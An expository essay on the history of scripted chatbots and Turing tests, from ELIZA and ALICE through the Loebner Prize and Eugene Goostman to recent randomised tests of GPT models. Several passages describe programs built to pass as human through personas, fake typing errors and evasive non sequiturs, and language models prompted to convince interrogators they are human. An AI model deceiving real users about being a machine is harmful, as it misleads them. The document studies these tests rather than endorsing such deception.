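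Taking the lead in conversation cannot fully explain why chatbots impress people. ELIZA did so even though Wilks and Catizone themselves describe it as passive. Systems built to understand can also take the lead. Of the programs that answered the Pittsburgh bus line in 2010, the one that gave callers the least freedom did best with the public. Control helps any program with a limited grasp of language. But the bus program had to use callers' answers to find a bus, while a chatbot can ask about a favourite film and ignore the reply.

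### The things people usually type

Wallace put ALICE on the web in November 1995 and waited to see what people would say to it. According to the Media Awareness Project's copy of *Approximating Life*, a magazine profile of him, they kept asking the same few questions, such as "Where do you live?" and "What do you look like?" He concluded that he could write replies to the most common inputs first and work down the list, without needing a program that could understand every sentence.

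He wrote them in AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language), which he designed for the purpose. Each rule, called a category, pairs a pattern with a template for the reply. This rule is modelled on one of his examples:

```
<category>
<pattern>I WANT TO KNOW WHO * WAS</pattern>
<template><srai>WHO WAS <star/></srai></template>
</category>
```

The asterisk stands for one or more words, and `<star/>` puts those words into the template. The tag `<srai>` sends the result back to the program as if the user had typed it. "I want to know who Socrates was" becomes "Who was Socrates", and a second category supplies the answer. With a few rules like this, the scriptwriter can reduce many ways of asking a question to one.

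ALICE had about 41,000 categories when Wallace described it, against roughly 200 in ELIZA by his count. He thought the more important difference was that he had records of what people typed. He pointed out that writing 10,000 questions and answers is very different from knowing which 10,000 questions are most likely. His software searched the records for inputs that had matched only a loose pattern and suggested more specific patterns. If somebody typed "I need help with my marriage" and it matched `I NEED HELP *`, the software would suggest `I NEED HELP WITH *`, and Wallace could write a reply for it.

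This works because of Zipf's law, a regularity named after the linguist George Zipf. In its simplest form, the second most common item in a collection occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. As an illustration, suppose that people type a million different forms of sentence with these frequencies. The share of all inputs that the k most common forms account for is

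(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000)

For k = 10,000, the numerator is about 9.79 and the denominator about 14.39, so the most common 1 per cent of forms would cover about 68 per cent of inputs.

| Most common forms with a prepared reply | Share of inputs covered |
|---|---|
| 200 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 41,000 | 78% |
| 237,000 | 90% |

By this reckoning, a small script covers a surprisingly large share of inputs, but doubling the script adds only about five percentage points. The figure of a million forms is arbitrary. With a billion, the same 10,000 replies would cover 46 per cent.

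In a 2002 Slashdot interview, *Alicebot Creator Dr. Richard Wallace Expounds*, Wallace said that almost everything people had said to his robot, ALICE, fell into about 45,000 categories. An input that falls into a category gets a reply, but the reply may have nothing to do with the input. One of ALICE's patterns is a single asterisk, which matches any input, and Wallace admits elsewhere that a "significant percentage" of inputs usually reach it. The program then picks a line such as "What's your sign?" to steer the user back to a topic it has replies for.

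Wallace found that about 2,000 words accounted for 95 per cent of the first words people typed, and that each first word was followed, on average, by just under two different second words. The second figure probably makes language look more predictable than it is, because a first word that appears only once in the records can have only one second word there, even if people might use many others.

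A match doesn't guarantee a sensible reply either. Game Developer, a trade publication, gives the example of a rule that answers `My name is *` with "It's good to meet you" and whatever text the user typed in place of the asterisk. A user who types "My name is Bob, because I was named after my father" gets the reply "It's good to meet you, Bob, because I was named after my father." DOCTOR made the same kind of mistake with the spoon.

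Wallace's law of averages holds only for a crowd of ordinary visitors, because it depends on users typing what others have typed before. One reader of the interview asked a bot called SlashWallace whether artificial intelligence would go on managing the public's expectations badly, and it replied, "Where did he get it?" An interrogator who makes up new questions will always be typing rare inputs, which the script handles worst.

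### Four exchanges and fifty

A short conversation also gives a program fewer chances to fail. In a simple model, each exchange has the same probability p of exposing the program, regardless of what came before. The probability that it gets through n exchanges without being exposed is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a friendly user has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the program in each exchange, it gets through four exchanges undetected 81 per cent of the time, and 50 exchanges 8 per cent of the time. If the user asks probing questions and that chance rises to 50 per cent, the program gets through four exchanges only 6 per cent of the time. The same program can therefore look convincing in a brief chat and hopeless in a long or hostile one.

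These values of p are invented, and the model wrongly assumes that exchanges are independent. One strange reply makes people suspicious, so they begin to probe and p rises. Scripts also run out of new material, as PARRY did when it told DOCTOR six times that it had been to the races. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* lists AIML programs' inability to sustain a long dialogue as one reason ALICE never passed a full Turing test.

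Differences between users have the opposite effect. Suppose half of them never notice anything and the other half have a 10 per cent chance of noticing something in each exchange. The average is still 5 per cent at the start, but about 50 per cent of conversations survive 50 exchanges instead of 8 per cent, because nearly all the remaining users are those who never notice.

Wallace's description of his users suggests that they did differ this much. Slashdot's *Dr. Richard Wallace, part 3* divides them into abusive users (10 to 20 per cent), average users (60 to 80 per cent) and critics, who know something about how such programs work. Critics reported unsatisfactory conversations much more often. Some average users talked to ALICE for hours, in conversations of up to 800 exchanges. If p were 5 per cent, the chance of a conversation lasting that long would be less than one in a million billion.

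These users may have known that ALICE was a program and enjoyed talking to it anyway. Wallace concedes that he could not tell whether they did. Someone who types "I think you are really a person", he says, may believe it or may only want to see how the robot will answer. A long conversation therefore does not prove that the user was deceived.

### A table of every conversation

All these explanations concern programs that sooner or later say something foolish. Block asked what we should think of a program that never does. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing. Block imagined a large team listing all of them and keeping those in which one side's replies are always sensible. To keep those replies consistent, the team might write what an imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.

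Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would answer any question sensibly for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers had thought of every clever remark beforehand.

Block compares canned replies to the moves of a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we learn nothing from them about his own ability. Block concludes that sensible replies, however many, are not enough for intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces them.

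The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block's own guess of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of 100 sentences. He replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, which a single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute. If his opponents add that an intelligent system must work without such an explosion of possibilities, they are setting a condition on its inner workings, which is what he was arguing for.

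McDermott (2013) challenges Block's verdict on the machine in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, arguing that Block draws attention to the simple search program when he should consider the whole table. If scientists one day wrote a program that models a human mind, an automatic process could in principle convert it into a table of all its possible replies, without anybody composing them. If we were willing to say that the original program thinks, McDermott sees no easy reason to deny that the table does too. *Behaviorism and psychologism* offers a different reply, that the machine's use of language, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

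For real programs, the size of the table matters more than this dispute. In a smaller version, the machine stores only one reply to each remark, so the possibilities multiply only with the interrogator's sentences. Block guesses that the interrogator's sixth sentence could still lead to any of 10⁹⁰ places in the table, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. No script has come close to covering every conversation, so a scripted chatbot that gets through an hour of conversation must do so partly because of what the interrogator chose to say.

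Block also suggested a more practical machine, which would combine a fairly small set of stored conversations with "a bag of tricks" like Weizenbaum's. This might be enough to match people in a long test, since they get bored, misread sentences and ramble. ALICE is close to this design, but Block's proof does not cover it, because the proof requires a machine with a sensible reply to everything. McDermott insists on this point, and complains that Block's argument has led many people to believe that wily programmers can always find enough tricks to fake intelligence. That belief has to be tested by experiment.

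### No limits on the questions

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) describes two attitudes that he thinks are both well founded. Most philosophers accept that passing the Turing test would not prove intelligence. Yet if a machine really passed a full test, only "orneriness" would make us deny that it was intelligent.

Dennett defended the full Turing test in *Can Machines Think?* (1985, reprinted 2004). He argued that an interrogator who can ask about anything can sample an enormous range of knowledge and skill with a few questions, so a machine without those abilities would soon fail. Firschein's *Turing Tests* (1986), a summary sent to an early internet discussion group, reports Dennett's view that people had misunderstood and misused the test. Judges who keep to polite small talk sample only the part of conversation that a scriptwriter can most easily prepare for.

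*Turing's Brainchild*, an essay on Turing's paper, compares his test to the net on a basketball hoop, which lets everyone see whether the ball went in. By Dennett's reasoning, the test gives such a clear result only if interrogators are free to ask what they like.

Dennett's argument is more relevant to real programs than Block's is, because it concerns questions a program has no prepared answer for. Turing's own examples illustrate this. When asked for a sonnet, his imaginary machine replies, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." Wallace copied the reply into ALICE, which returns it to anyone who asks for a sonnet. He also points out that the machine's answer to Turing's addition problem is wrong by 100, and suggests that Turing may have had in mind a machine that worked by deception, as ALICE does.

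A scriptwriter can prepare a reply to any question that Turing published. But an interrogator can ask for the sum of any two five-digit numbers, and there are about eight billion ways to choose them. ALICE usually answered sums with a wild guess. Wallace notes that an AIML program could pass them to a calculator, but then the right answer would come from calculation rather than a prepared reply.

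## Contests before human judges

In 1990 Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, established an annual prize for the program that judges found most like a person. Judges typed messages to hidden programs and people. The winner received a medal and a small sum, even if it fooled nobody. Loebner also promised $100,000 for a program that passed a full Turing test. The contest ran every year from 1991 to 2019, and most of the winners were scripted chatbots.

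Scripted chatbots had few other kinds of program to beat. Discover (1992) reports that the organisers of the first contest announced more than 130 requests for application forms, but received only slightly more programs than the six they accepted. Shieber says almost all the entrants were amateurs, because researchers thought working on the prize would not advance their field. Douglas Lenat, who was trying to give a computer common sense by entering millions of everyday facts, told Discover that his team would expect to win an unrestricted contest if it entered, but no program of his is among the winners. The contests therefore show which chatbots judges preferred and how often judges mistook one for a person, but not how a system built to understand would have done.

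### Boston, November 1991

The first contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston. Weizenbaum and the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine sat on the prize committee. The day before the contest, Quine expected the programs to fool nobody, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Computer Contest to Be Held* (1991).

The organisers recruited the judges through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little more than an ability to type. *Turing Test, Etc* (Seibel, 1992) describes the interviews. Applicants chatted with ELIZA for a few minutes on a laptop with no wires attached, then said whether they thought they had been talking to a human or a computer. More than half said a human. No program did that well in the contest itself, but the applicants had no human partner for comparison.

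The committee planned for ten judges to talk to six programs and four people for about 15 minutes each. The rented computers failed, and after almost two hours of repairs the contest began with only two of the four people. The organisers also cut each conversation to about seven minutes so that reporters could meet their deadlines. Each terminal was labelled with its topic, and judges had to keep to it and avoid "trickery or guile".

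Afterwards, each judge ranked all eight partners from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. The average rank decided the prize. The line was only for information, but newspapers based their headlines on it.

| Topic | Partner | Judges who got it wrong, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whimsical conversation | Joseph Weintraub's program | 5 |
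| Problems in relationships | Kenneth Colby's program | 2 |
| Second-grade school topics | A program playing a seven-year-old girl | 1 |
| Burgundy wines; dry martinis; small talk | Three other programs | 0 |
| Shakespeare | Cynthia Clay, a writer | 3 |
| Women's clothing | Lisette Gozo | None reported |

According to Shieber's figures, the judges on average ranked both people above every program. They took a program for a person in 8 of 60 judgments (13 per cent) and a person for a program in at least 3 of 20 (15 per cent), so the two error rates were similar. At least one judge decided that Clay was a machine, reasoning that no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

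Other accounts give slightly different counts. The Computer Museum's *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992) and Seibel both report that two judges misjudged Clay. The museum also reports that four programs fooled somebody, compared with three in Shieber's figures.

The loss of two people also affected the scores. The organisers had told the judges that at least two of their partners were human. With only two people left, a judge who classed one of them as a machine had to class at least one machine as human to follow this instruction. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who ran the contest, replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases, and that two judges had ignored the instruction. He added that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above one or both of the real people. The instruction therefore cannot explain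 most of the winner's success. But because there were only ten judges, the true rate at which judges would take the program for a person could plausibly be from about 19 to 81 per cent.

### Whimsical conversation

Weintraub's entry was a version of PC Therapist, which he had written after finding ELIZA repetitive and boring. It stored thousands of quotations and had rules for turning the user's words around. *Discover* describes it as analysing the grammar of each sentence, but Hutchens (1997), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, concluded from its conversations that it was probably just a descendant of ELIZA.

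The program's mistakes support Hutchens's claim. When a judge complained that it was making things difficult and ended the sentence with "aren't you", the program asked what made the judge think it was "trying to make this difficult for you aren't i?" DOCTOR's published rules produce the same error if the user leaves out the comma before "aren't you".

The judges saw each message appear one keystroke at a time, so Weintraub made the program type wrong letters and correct them. Another program also made a deliberate mistake, but it typed the correction ten times faster than any person could.

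The museum printed an exchange in which a judge said he was not sure what "whimsical" meant. The program asked whether this uncertainty was why he had come to it. When he answered, "Probably," the program replied, "Probably no invention came more easily to man than heaven." It had apparently used that word to find a quotation. The judge joined in and typed that he was in the clouds now.

Shieber coined the term "PARRY's finesse" for this program, and Epstein explained its success in much the same way. He said that people tolerate nonsense from wise men, poets and the mentally ill, and still accept them as human.

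Rose-Ann San Martino, one of the judges, found that the two surest signs of a program were repeated answers and failure to answer the question. The program playing a seven-year-old showed both. Asked about maths, and later about learning to read, it replied each time, "Acts are the way we make changes." San Martino thought it was "either a really obnoxious person or a really bad program". Weintraub's program also ignored questions, but she felt that it had a personality, and was left with "a sort of sadness" when she learned it was not a person.

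### Zoos, dogs and marmosets

At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program later repeated it. Shieber pointed out that this broke the rule against trickery. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which also broke the rule.

The referees had discussed the rule with the committee the night before. Somebody suggested allowing any remark that a judge might make to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. Shieber tests this with the topic of Washington, DC. A visitor could naturally ask "Are there any zoos in Washington?" or ask about crime. "Is Washington bigger than a breadbasket?" is clearly a trick. "Are there any dogs in Washington?" is odd, although asking whether there are many dogs sounds better. Asking whether Washington has many marmosets is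 odd too, but asking about marmosets in the Washington zoo is reasonable.

A list of forbidden words could not separate the allowed questions from the banned ones, because both use almost the same words. To tell them apart, a referee has to know what a visitor might want to find out, and that everybody already knows there are dogs in a city. The programs lacked this kind of knowledge. A person can answer the question about dogs at once, but a scriptwriter would hardly think to prepare for it, so a ban on odd questions excludes the ones a scripted program is least able to answer.

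The limit on topics was no easier to apply. One judge asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". The referees watching over Clay's shoulder could not agree whether the question was about Shakespeare. She typed "His brooding" and changed the subject back to the plays.

Shieber thought the committee had confused a domain with a task. Finance is a domain, and withdrawing money from an account is a task that a program can do. A narrower domain does not necessarily make the task easier. Talking naturally about Burgundy still requires most of what a person needs to talk about anything. Shieber compared the rule to limiting Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator to even numbers, which would not have made it easier to build.

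### When judges could ask anything

Weintraub won again in 1992 with a program that discussed "men vs. women"; only three programs entered. The organisers kept the restriction on topics for the third contest, according to Education Week (1993), and referees walked around the room monitoring the conversations. Weintraub's program, now discussing "liberal or conservative", beat two others. Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994) reports that judges mistook two of the five hidden people for programs, and that one judge ranked Weintraub's program above both of them.

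In 1995 the organisers removed the limits on topic and allowed judges to ask trick questions or type gibberish. Hutchens writes that the programs did considerably worse than in earlier years. But all the judges that year worked in the computer industry, most of them as journalists, so the new rules may not have been the only reason.

Two kinds of scripted program also competed in the 1995 contest. Thomas Whalen had won in 1994 with TIPS, a system for answering questions on a single topic. For the open contest, he gave his program the character of a cleaner who worked nights and could barely read, so it would not need to discuss books, newspapers or evening television. The cleaner feared that his boss would fire him over a stolen radio. Whalen had prepared answers about this and hoped that judges would ask.

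One judge learned where the cleaner worked and why his boss was angry. In between, the program insulted the judge but could not discuss the insult. When the judge asked about it, the program typed "I don't know", "Huh?" and "Beats me".

Weintraub's program, PC Therapist, had no such story. When a judge asked who Muddy Waters was, it replied with a saying about people who drink only water, apparently because it had matched the blues singer's surname. It still won, ahead of Whalen's program. Whalen blamed his loss on his refusal to use non sequiturs, at which PC Therapist excelled. Hutchens considered Whalen's approach more sophisticated.

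This is some support for the idea that judges prefer an amusing program to an informative one. However, unlike SHRDLU, TIPS gave answers that Whalen had written in advance. Weintraub's program also had wider coverage, since it could respond to anything with a joke.

Hutchens won the next contest, in 1996. He had entered two programs, which he called "nothing more than glorious hacks", and he explained in his paper why he thought the contest was "doomed to failure".

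### CONVERSE and Catherine

CONVERSE, the 1997 winner, combined a script with some tools from language research. Its persona was Catherine, a 26-year-old British woman who lived in New York and edited a magazine like *Vanity Fair*. Wilks and Catizone explain that the program kept the facts about her in a database, including her looks, birthday, star sign, tastes and whether she had a boyfriend. The database could also hold facts about her mother, her boss and other people she knew.

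A writer sketched each script on paper, then used an editing program to enter it and set what CONVERSE would say next depending on how the user responded. The topics included crime, religion, mobile phones and *The Simpsons*. A second module detected questions and tried to answer them from the databases. A thesaurus helped it recognise synonyms, and a dictionary of proper names made Catherine seem to have heard of many people and things that the scripts did not mention.

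The two modules competed for control, and the programmers could set weights that made either one more likely to win. More weight on the scripts made Catherine pursue her own subject. More weight on the listening module should have made her more likely to break off for a question, such as the one about sculpture that she ignored three times. Wilks and Catizone thought a companion could be a little unpredictable, but that a program giving advice about an operation should always answer a question. In principle, they could have trained the weights to improve the system's performance, but they describe this as future work.

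The printed extract, in which the judge asks no questions, shows how the scripts worked. Catherine greets the judge, Elliott, by name and asks whether he saw a television report about a lesbian couple at a White House party. The party had just taken place, so somebody must have written these lines shortly before the contest. The judge says he thinks it was a publicity stunt, and that Bill Clinton wants the gay vote and may have no real friends. Catherine replies, "You really don't like the guy". This fits well, presumably because the script had a branch for hostile answers.

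A little later the judge says that the country needs a leader with courage, who does not follow opinion polls. Catherine answers, "I guess that means you really think there's serious", followed by a reference to Whitewater, a scandal over the Clintons' property dealings. The judge has not mentioned any scandal, but "I guess that means" makes the change of subject sound like a conclusion drawn from his words. He supplies the missing connection himself by mentioning dead men and lost papers. Catherine then asks, "But how do you actually feel about him", and the judge repeats what he has been telling her for about six minutes.

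The judges could ask about anything that year, so CONVERSE was not protected by a restricted topic, as Weintraub's program had been in 1991. It chose its own subject by talking first. It narrowly beat an Australian entry that posed as a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island and using the web to call for help. Wilks and Catizone call that program the 1998 winner, but Robby Garner's Albert One won in both 1998 and 1999.

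### From ALICE to Mitsuku

Richard Wallace's ALICE, written in AIML, won the Loebner Prize in 2000, 2001 and 2004. According to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000), each judge in 2000 talked to six programs and four people for about 15 minutes each and rated them for "responsiveness" and "human quality". Loebner offered $25,000 that year to the first program that judges could not tell from a person by text alone.

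The hidden human participants continued to cause judging errors. In 2001 a judge remarked that his partner was making mistakes and asked if it was feeling all right. The partner replied, "I need oil." The International Herald Tribune (2001) reports that a human typed this. A judge looking for canned jokes could reasonably have suspected a machine.

One later winner, Rollo Carpenter's Jabberwacky, learned from what people typed to it instead of relying on hand-written replies. It won under two names, in 2005 and 2006. The 2008 winner, Elbot, fooled only 3 of 12 judges. Strickland (2008), in *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short*, notes that no program reached the 30 per cent rate of wrong identifications that Turing forecast. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics who organised that year's contest, said that the machines could fool "some of the people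 some of the time".

The length of the conversations changed repeatedly. Judges had five minutes with each partner in 2003, more than 20 minutes with each pair in 2004, five minutes with each pair in 2008, and 25 minutes from 2010. An increase in the number of judges who mistook a program for a person could therefore be due to a shorter test, and the list of winners is not reliable evidence of a steady trend in the technology.

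The choice of judges also mattered. In 2011 the organisers added a junior panel, which talked to the same four programs as the main panel. The main judges ranked Rosette first and Tutor last, while the junior judges ranked Tutor joint first and Rosette last. Both panels may have been right, since under the rules they were judging which program seemed most human, and this may depend on whom a judge usually talks to.

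Steve Worswick's Mitsuku won the Loebner Prize in 2013, came last of four finalists in 2014, and won again every year from 2016 to 2019. For the final contest, the organisers dropped the Turing test, and members of the public talked to 17 chatbots knowing that none was human. The contest was defunct by 2020, and nobody had won its $25,000 or $100,000 prizes. The larger prize also required a program to understand pictures and sound.

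### The boy from Odesa

The most famous claim that a program had passed the Turing test came from a different series of contests and concerned Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that played a 13-year-old boy from Odesa with a pet guinea pig. One of its programmers, Vladimir Veselov, explained that a boy of that age is "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing". Judges could also excuse the boy's mistakes in English because it was a foreign language to him. PARRY's persona as a patient had similarly given judges a reason to excuse its odd replies.

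Goostman had come second in the Loebner contests of 2005 and 2008. In June 2012, at a contest with 30 judges at Bletchley Park, it convinced 29 per cent that it was human. On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, Warwick organised another contest at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges each talked to five programs, and to a person alongside each program, for five minutes at a time. Goostman convinced ten judges, or 33 per cent, and Warwick announced that it was the first machine to pass the Turing test.

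Warwick acknowledged that people had made such claims before. He argued that his contest included more simultaneous comparisons than any earlier one, was independently verified, and set no questions or topics in advance. The last point does distinguish Goostman's score from the 50 per cent that Weintraub's program achieved in 1991.

Even so, the claim depends on treating Turing's forecast as a pass mark. If two of the ten judges Goostman fooled had decided differently, it would have scored 27 per cent and failed. Fooling ten of 30 judges is consistent with a true rate of about 17 to 53 per cent, so the contest could not establish whether that rate was above 30 per cent. In 2008, Elbot missed the mark by one judge. It fooled 3 of 12, and a fourth would have given it the same 33 per cent as Goostman.

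Critics also pointed out that Goostman was not the first to do so well. At a festival in 2011, a version of Carpenter's later chatbot Cleverbot had received 59.3 per cent of 1,334 votes, though most of the voters were audience members who had not asked the questions. Carpenter said that such tests can show only that a machine imitates intelligence.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist, thought that an untrained judge could easily mistake Goostman's wit for reality, but that its constant evasions would be obvious to anyone who understood how such programs work. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, said the announcement devalued real research. Epstein, who had run the first Loebner contest, wrote a letter to *The Guardian*. AIBRT, a research institute, lists it under a title that calls claims that a program had passed the test "nonsense".

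Goostman persuaded ten judges who were short of time but free to ask hard questions, which shows that a well-chosen persona can work under those conditions. No version of the program without the boy's age and nationality took part, so the contest did not test whether Goostman would have done as well without them.

### Springs, aerofoils and Mozart's coach

After the 1991 contest, Epstein said he had learned that "little progress has been made in the last twenty-five years", meaning since ELIZA. Shieber thought this conclusion reflected the prize more than the research.

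Shieber compared the Loebner Prize with a successful one, the £5,000 that the industrialist Henry Kremer offered in 1959 for a human-powered aircraft that could fly a half-mile figure of eight. A team led by Paul MacCready won it in 1977. Hardly anyone had been working on the problem, so the money attracted people to it. Scientists already understood the aerodynamics and the human body well enough, and what remained was hard engineering. Shieber argued that a technology prize needs a clear purpose and a goal just beyond what people can do.

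Then he imagined the same kind of prize in 1492, when Leonardo da Vinci was alive. The judges must give an award every year to whoever flies highest. A clever man wins the first contest with big springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the aerofoil, the curved shape that lets a wing lift an aircraft, within a year, so everyone else builds bigger springs. After 25 years the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress in flight. Meanwhile, Leonardo has been studying birds and anatomy, but his work does not help anyone jump higher.

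Shieber thought scripted chatbots could win the Loebner Prize contest without bringing real conversation with computers any closer. Research on grammar and meaning might lead to such conversation one day, but it would not win the next year's medal. He did not think better rules could solve the problem. He noted that entrants were moving towards keyword-spotting and other tricks suited to the test even in DARPA's Message Understanding Conferences, whose tests had right answers. He proposed that experts instead give an occasional award for an important discovery, whether or not it made a program more convincing.

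Wilks and Catizone drew the opposite lesson from the same history. They complained that theorists had filled conferences with papers on systems that barely functioned, and that chatbots on the web merely repeated old demonstrations. In their view, "only the Loebner competition" had turned research back towards robust and realistic performance. Entrants had to produce a program that strangers could talk to about anything, and a good theory could not make up for a program that broke down.

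CONVERSE is the best evidence that the contests encouraged work on realistic performance. It was much larger than earlier entries, and its builders had to make a parser, a thesaurus and databases work together fast enough for conversation on an ordinary personal computer. But other projects also aimed at realistic performance. By 1997 the ATIS tests had compared systems on the same questions about flights, and strangers had telephoned Dialogos to ask about Italian trains. These programs had to give useful answers but did not have to seem human.

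Wilks and Catizone also admit that they based CONVERSE on hunches and did not intend it as scientific research, much as Shieber expected of contestants. But they planned to use their research on beliefs and intentions to improve how the program interpreted what people said to it, so winning with shortcuts did not stop them from working on the harder problem of understanding language.

Loebner answered Shieber in *Why a Loebner Prize*. He said his first purpose was to develop the Turing test, which people had discussed for decades without carrying it out. His second was to advance artificial intelligence. He insisted on an award every year so that people could make long-term plans, since a researcher who needed ten years would know there would still be a prize at the end. He expected early winners to be primitive and their faults to encourage others to enter.

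Loebner's other reply was about Mozart, who complained in 1781 that the mail coach to Vienna had hurt his backside. Loebner suggested that if people had once tried hard to fly with springs, they might have understood stress and strain sooner and built more comfortable coaches. Research often helps with problems other than the one it was meant to solve. His third purpose was a social experiment to see whether one person's small effort could spur work across a whole field.

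The first claim needs correcting because Colby and Hilf had asked psychiatrists in 1972 to pick out a program, though only from transcripts. The argument about long-term planning is better, but it doesn't account for who receives the money in the meantime. Weintraub won four of the first five prizes, while someone working on a deeper method would have earned nothing until their program could beat his. A yearly prize of about $2,000 was also too small to pay for such work.

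Loebner did accept one of Shieber's objections. In a letter that Salon (2003) printed, he called the restriction on topics "horrible" and asked how the contest now differed from Turing's test. One difference was that the contest had to have a winner, so the best program received a medal however far it fell short of a person, which was Turing's standard of comparison.

Relations with researchers stayed poor. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, offered a "Minsky Loebner Prize Revocation Prize" to anyone who could stop the contest, and Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor. Neil Bishop, quoted in Salon (2003), thought that researchers who wanted machines to understand had very little respect for programs that imitated people. In an email, *Re: Turing Test question*, Loebner (2001) recalled that his whole prize committee had resigned. Dennett, the committee's former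 chairman, was kinder in his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008), where he wrote that the contests and the arguments about them had produced "important and unanticipated observations".

Later events support Shieber on the main point. A scripted chatbot won the last traditional Loebner contest, in 2018. Interrogators have since judged GPT-4.5 to be the human more often than they chose the real person. GPT-4.5 came out of research on predicting text, which for years would not have produced a winning entry.

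## Randomised Turing tests with ELIZA as a baseline

Entrants to the contests were self-selected, and each program usually met a few dozen judges at most. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have since run online Turing tests with hundreds or thousands of games, in which a computer matched interrogators with witnesses largely at random. They wanted to know whether language models could pass for human, and included ELIZA mainly to check that interrogators were paying attention.

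A program is usually said to pass if interrogators do no better at spotting it than they would by guessing. But any program would pass with bored interrogators who click at random. If the same people reliably reject ELIZA, boredom cannot explain why another program passed. Colby and Hilf's random version of PARRY had served as a similar check, which their readers failed.

### The website

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes a public website where visitors questioned one witness for up to five minutes and then decided whether it was human. The machine witnesses were ELIZA and two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Jones and Bergen tried 45 combinations of model, settings and prompt, the written instructions a language model receives before a conversation starts. Their ELIZA was a recent Python program with the DOCTOR script, not Weizenbaum's own code.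 It also ran without the introduction he recommended, since visitors had come to identify a machine rather than talk to a psychiatrist.

After exclusions, 4,730 games remained. Interrogators judged real people to be human in 66 per cent of games. They judged the best GPT-4 prompt to be human in 49.7 per cent of its 855 games, ELIZA in 22 per cent of 171, and the best GPT-3.5 prompt in 20 per cent of 79. Several GPT-4 prompts also scored below ELIZA.

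Jones and Bergen wrote that ELIZA outperformed GPT-3.5. That is true of the scores, but a gap of two percentage points in so few games means very little. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move it, is

√(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 171 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 79) ≈ 0.055

or 5.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side of the observed gap, so ELIZA's true rate could plausibly be anything from 9 points below GPT-3.5's to 13 points above it. To detect a real gap of two points reliably, each program would have to play about 6,500 games.

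Comparing ELIZA with only the best GPT-3.5 prompt makes GPT-3.5 look better than it was overall. The four GPT-3.5 prompts that Jones and Bergen list passed in about 24 of 149 games, or 16 per cent. ELIZA did better than that, but the difference could be due to chance. Among visitors playing their first game, the order was reversed, with ELIZA passing in 15 per cent of 39 games and the best GPT-3.5 prompt in 26 per cent of 19.

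The website chose programs only partly at random, because it gave more games to those that had done well so far. Visitors were unpaid and came through social media, and some human witnesses pretended to be machines for fun. Jones and Bergen called the study exploratory and planned a stricter one.

### One game each

Jones and Bergen (2024) report the stricter study in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They published their hypotheses in advance and recruited 500 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. A computer assigned about 100 of them to be witnesses and the rest to question GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or one of these witnesses. Each participant played once, so nobody could learn from earlier games.

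With about 100 games for each kind of witness, interrogators judged people to be human 67 per cent of the time, GPT-4 54 per cent, GPT-3.5 50 per cent and ELIZA 22 per cent. GPT-3.5 now led ELIZA by 28 points, with a confidence interval of roughly 15 to 41, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the gap. ELIZA also worked as a check, since interrogators judged it to be a machine far more often than human, and were right about it more often when they felt surer.

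A better prompt can't be the whole reason for GPT-3.5's improvement. The 2024 prompt was a lightly edited version of Dragon, the website's most successful prompt. With Dragon, GPT-3.5 had passed in only 14 per cent of 28 games on the website. Something else must have changed too, perhaps the version of GPT-3.5 or the kind of people asking the questions. The 2023 scores are therefore a poor guide to how GPT-3.5 compares with ELIZA in general.

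### Side by side with a person

In 2025 Jones and Bergen reported a test with two witnesses, as in Turing's own game. The interrogator saw a split screen, with a person on one side and a program on the other, and after up to five minutes had to say which was the person. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer test.

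The scores are not on the same scale as before. When interrogators must pick one of two witnesses, a program that seems exactly as human as its rival wins 50 per cent of the time. With a single witness, it would need to match the 67 per cent that real people scored. We can convert roughly from one scale to the other by supposing that an interrogator forms a separate opinion of each witness and tosses a coin if the two opinions agree:

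expected win rate = 50% + (program's pass rate − people's pass rate) ÷ 2

By this formula, ELIZA's 22 per cent in 2024 corresponds to a win rate of about 27 per cent, and GPT-4's 54 per cent to about 43 per cent. GPT-4 was judged human about as often as guessing would predict, but less often than real people were.

Jones and Bergen ran the five-minute test with undergraduates and again with people recruited through Prolific. They tested two later OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Some of the models had a prompt with a detailed persona. The prompts for the others contained only the rules, some recent news and the goal of convincing the interrogator that the model was human. The longer, 15-minute test used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

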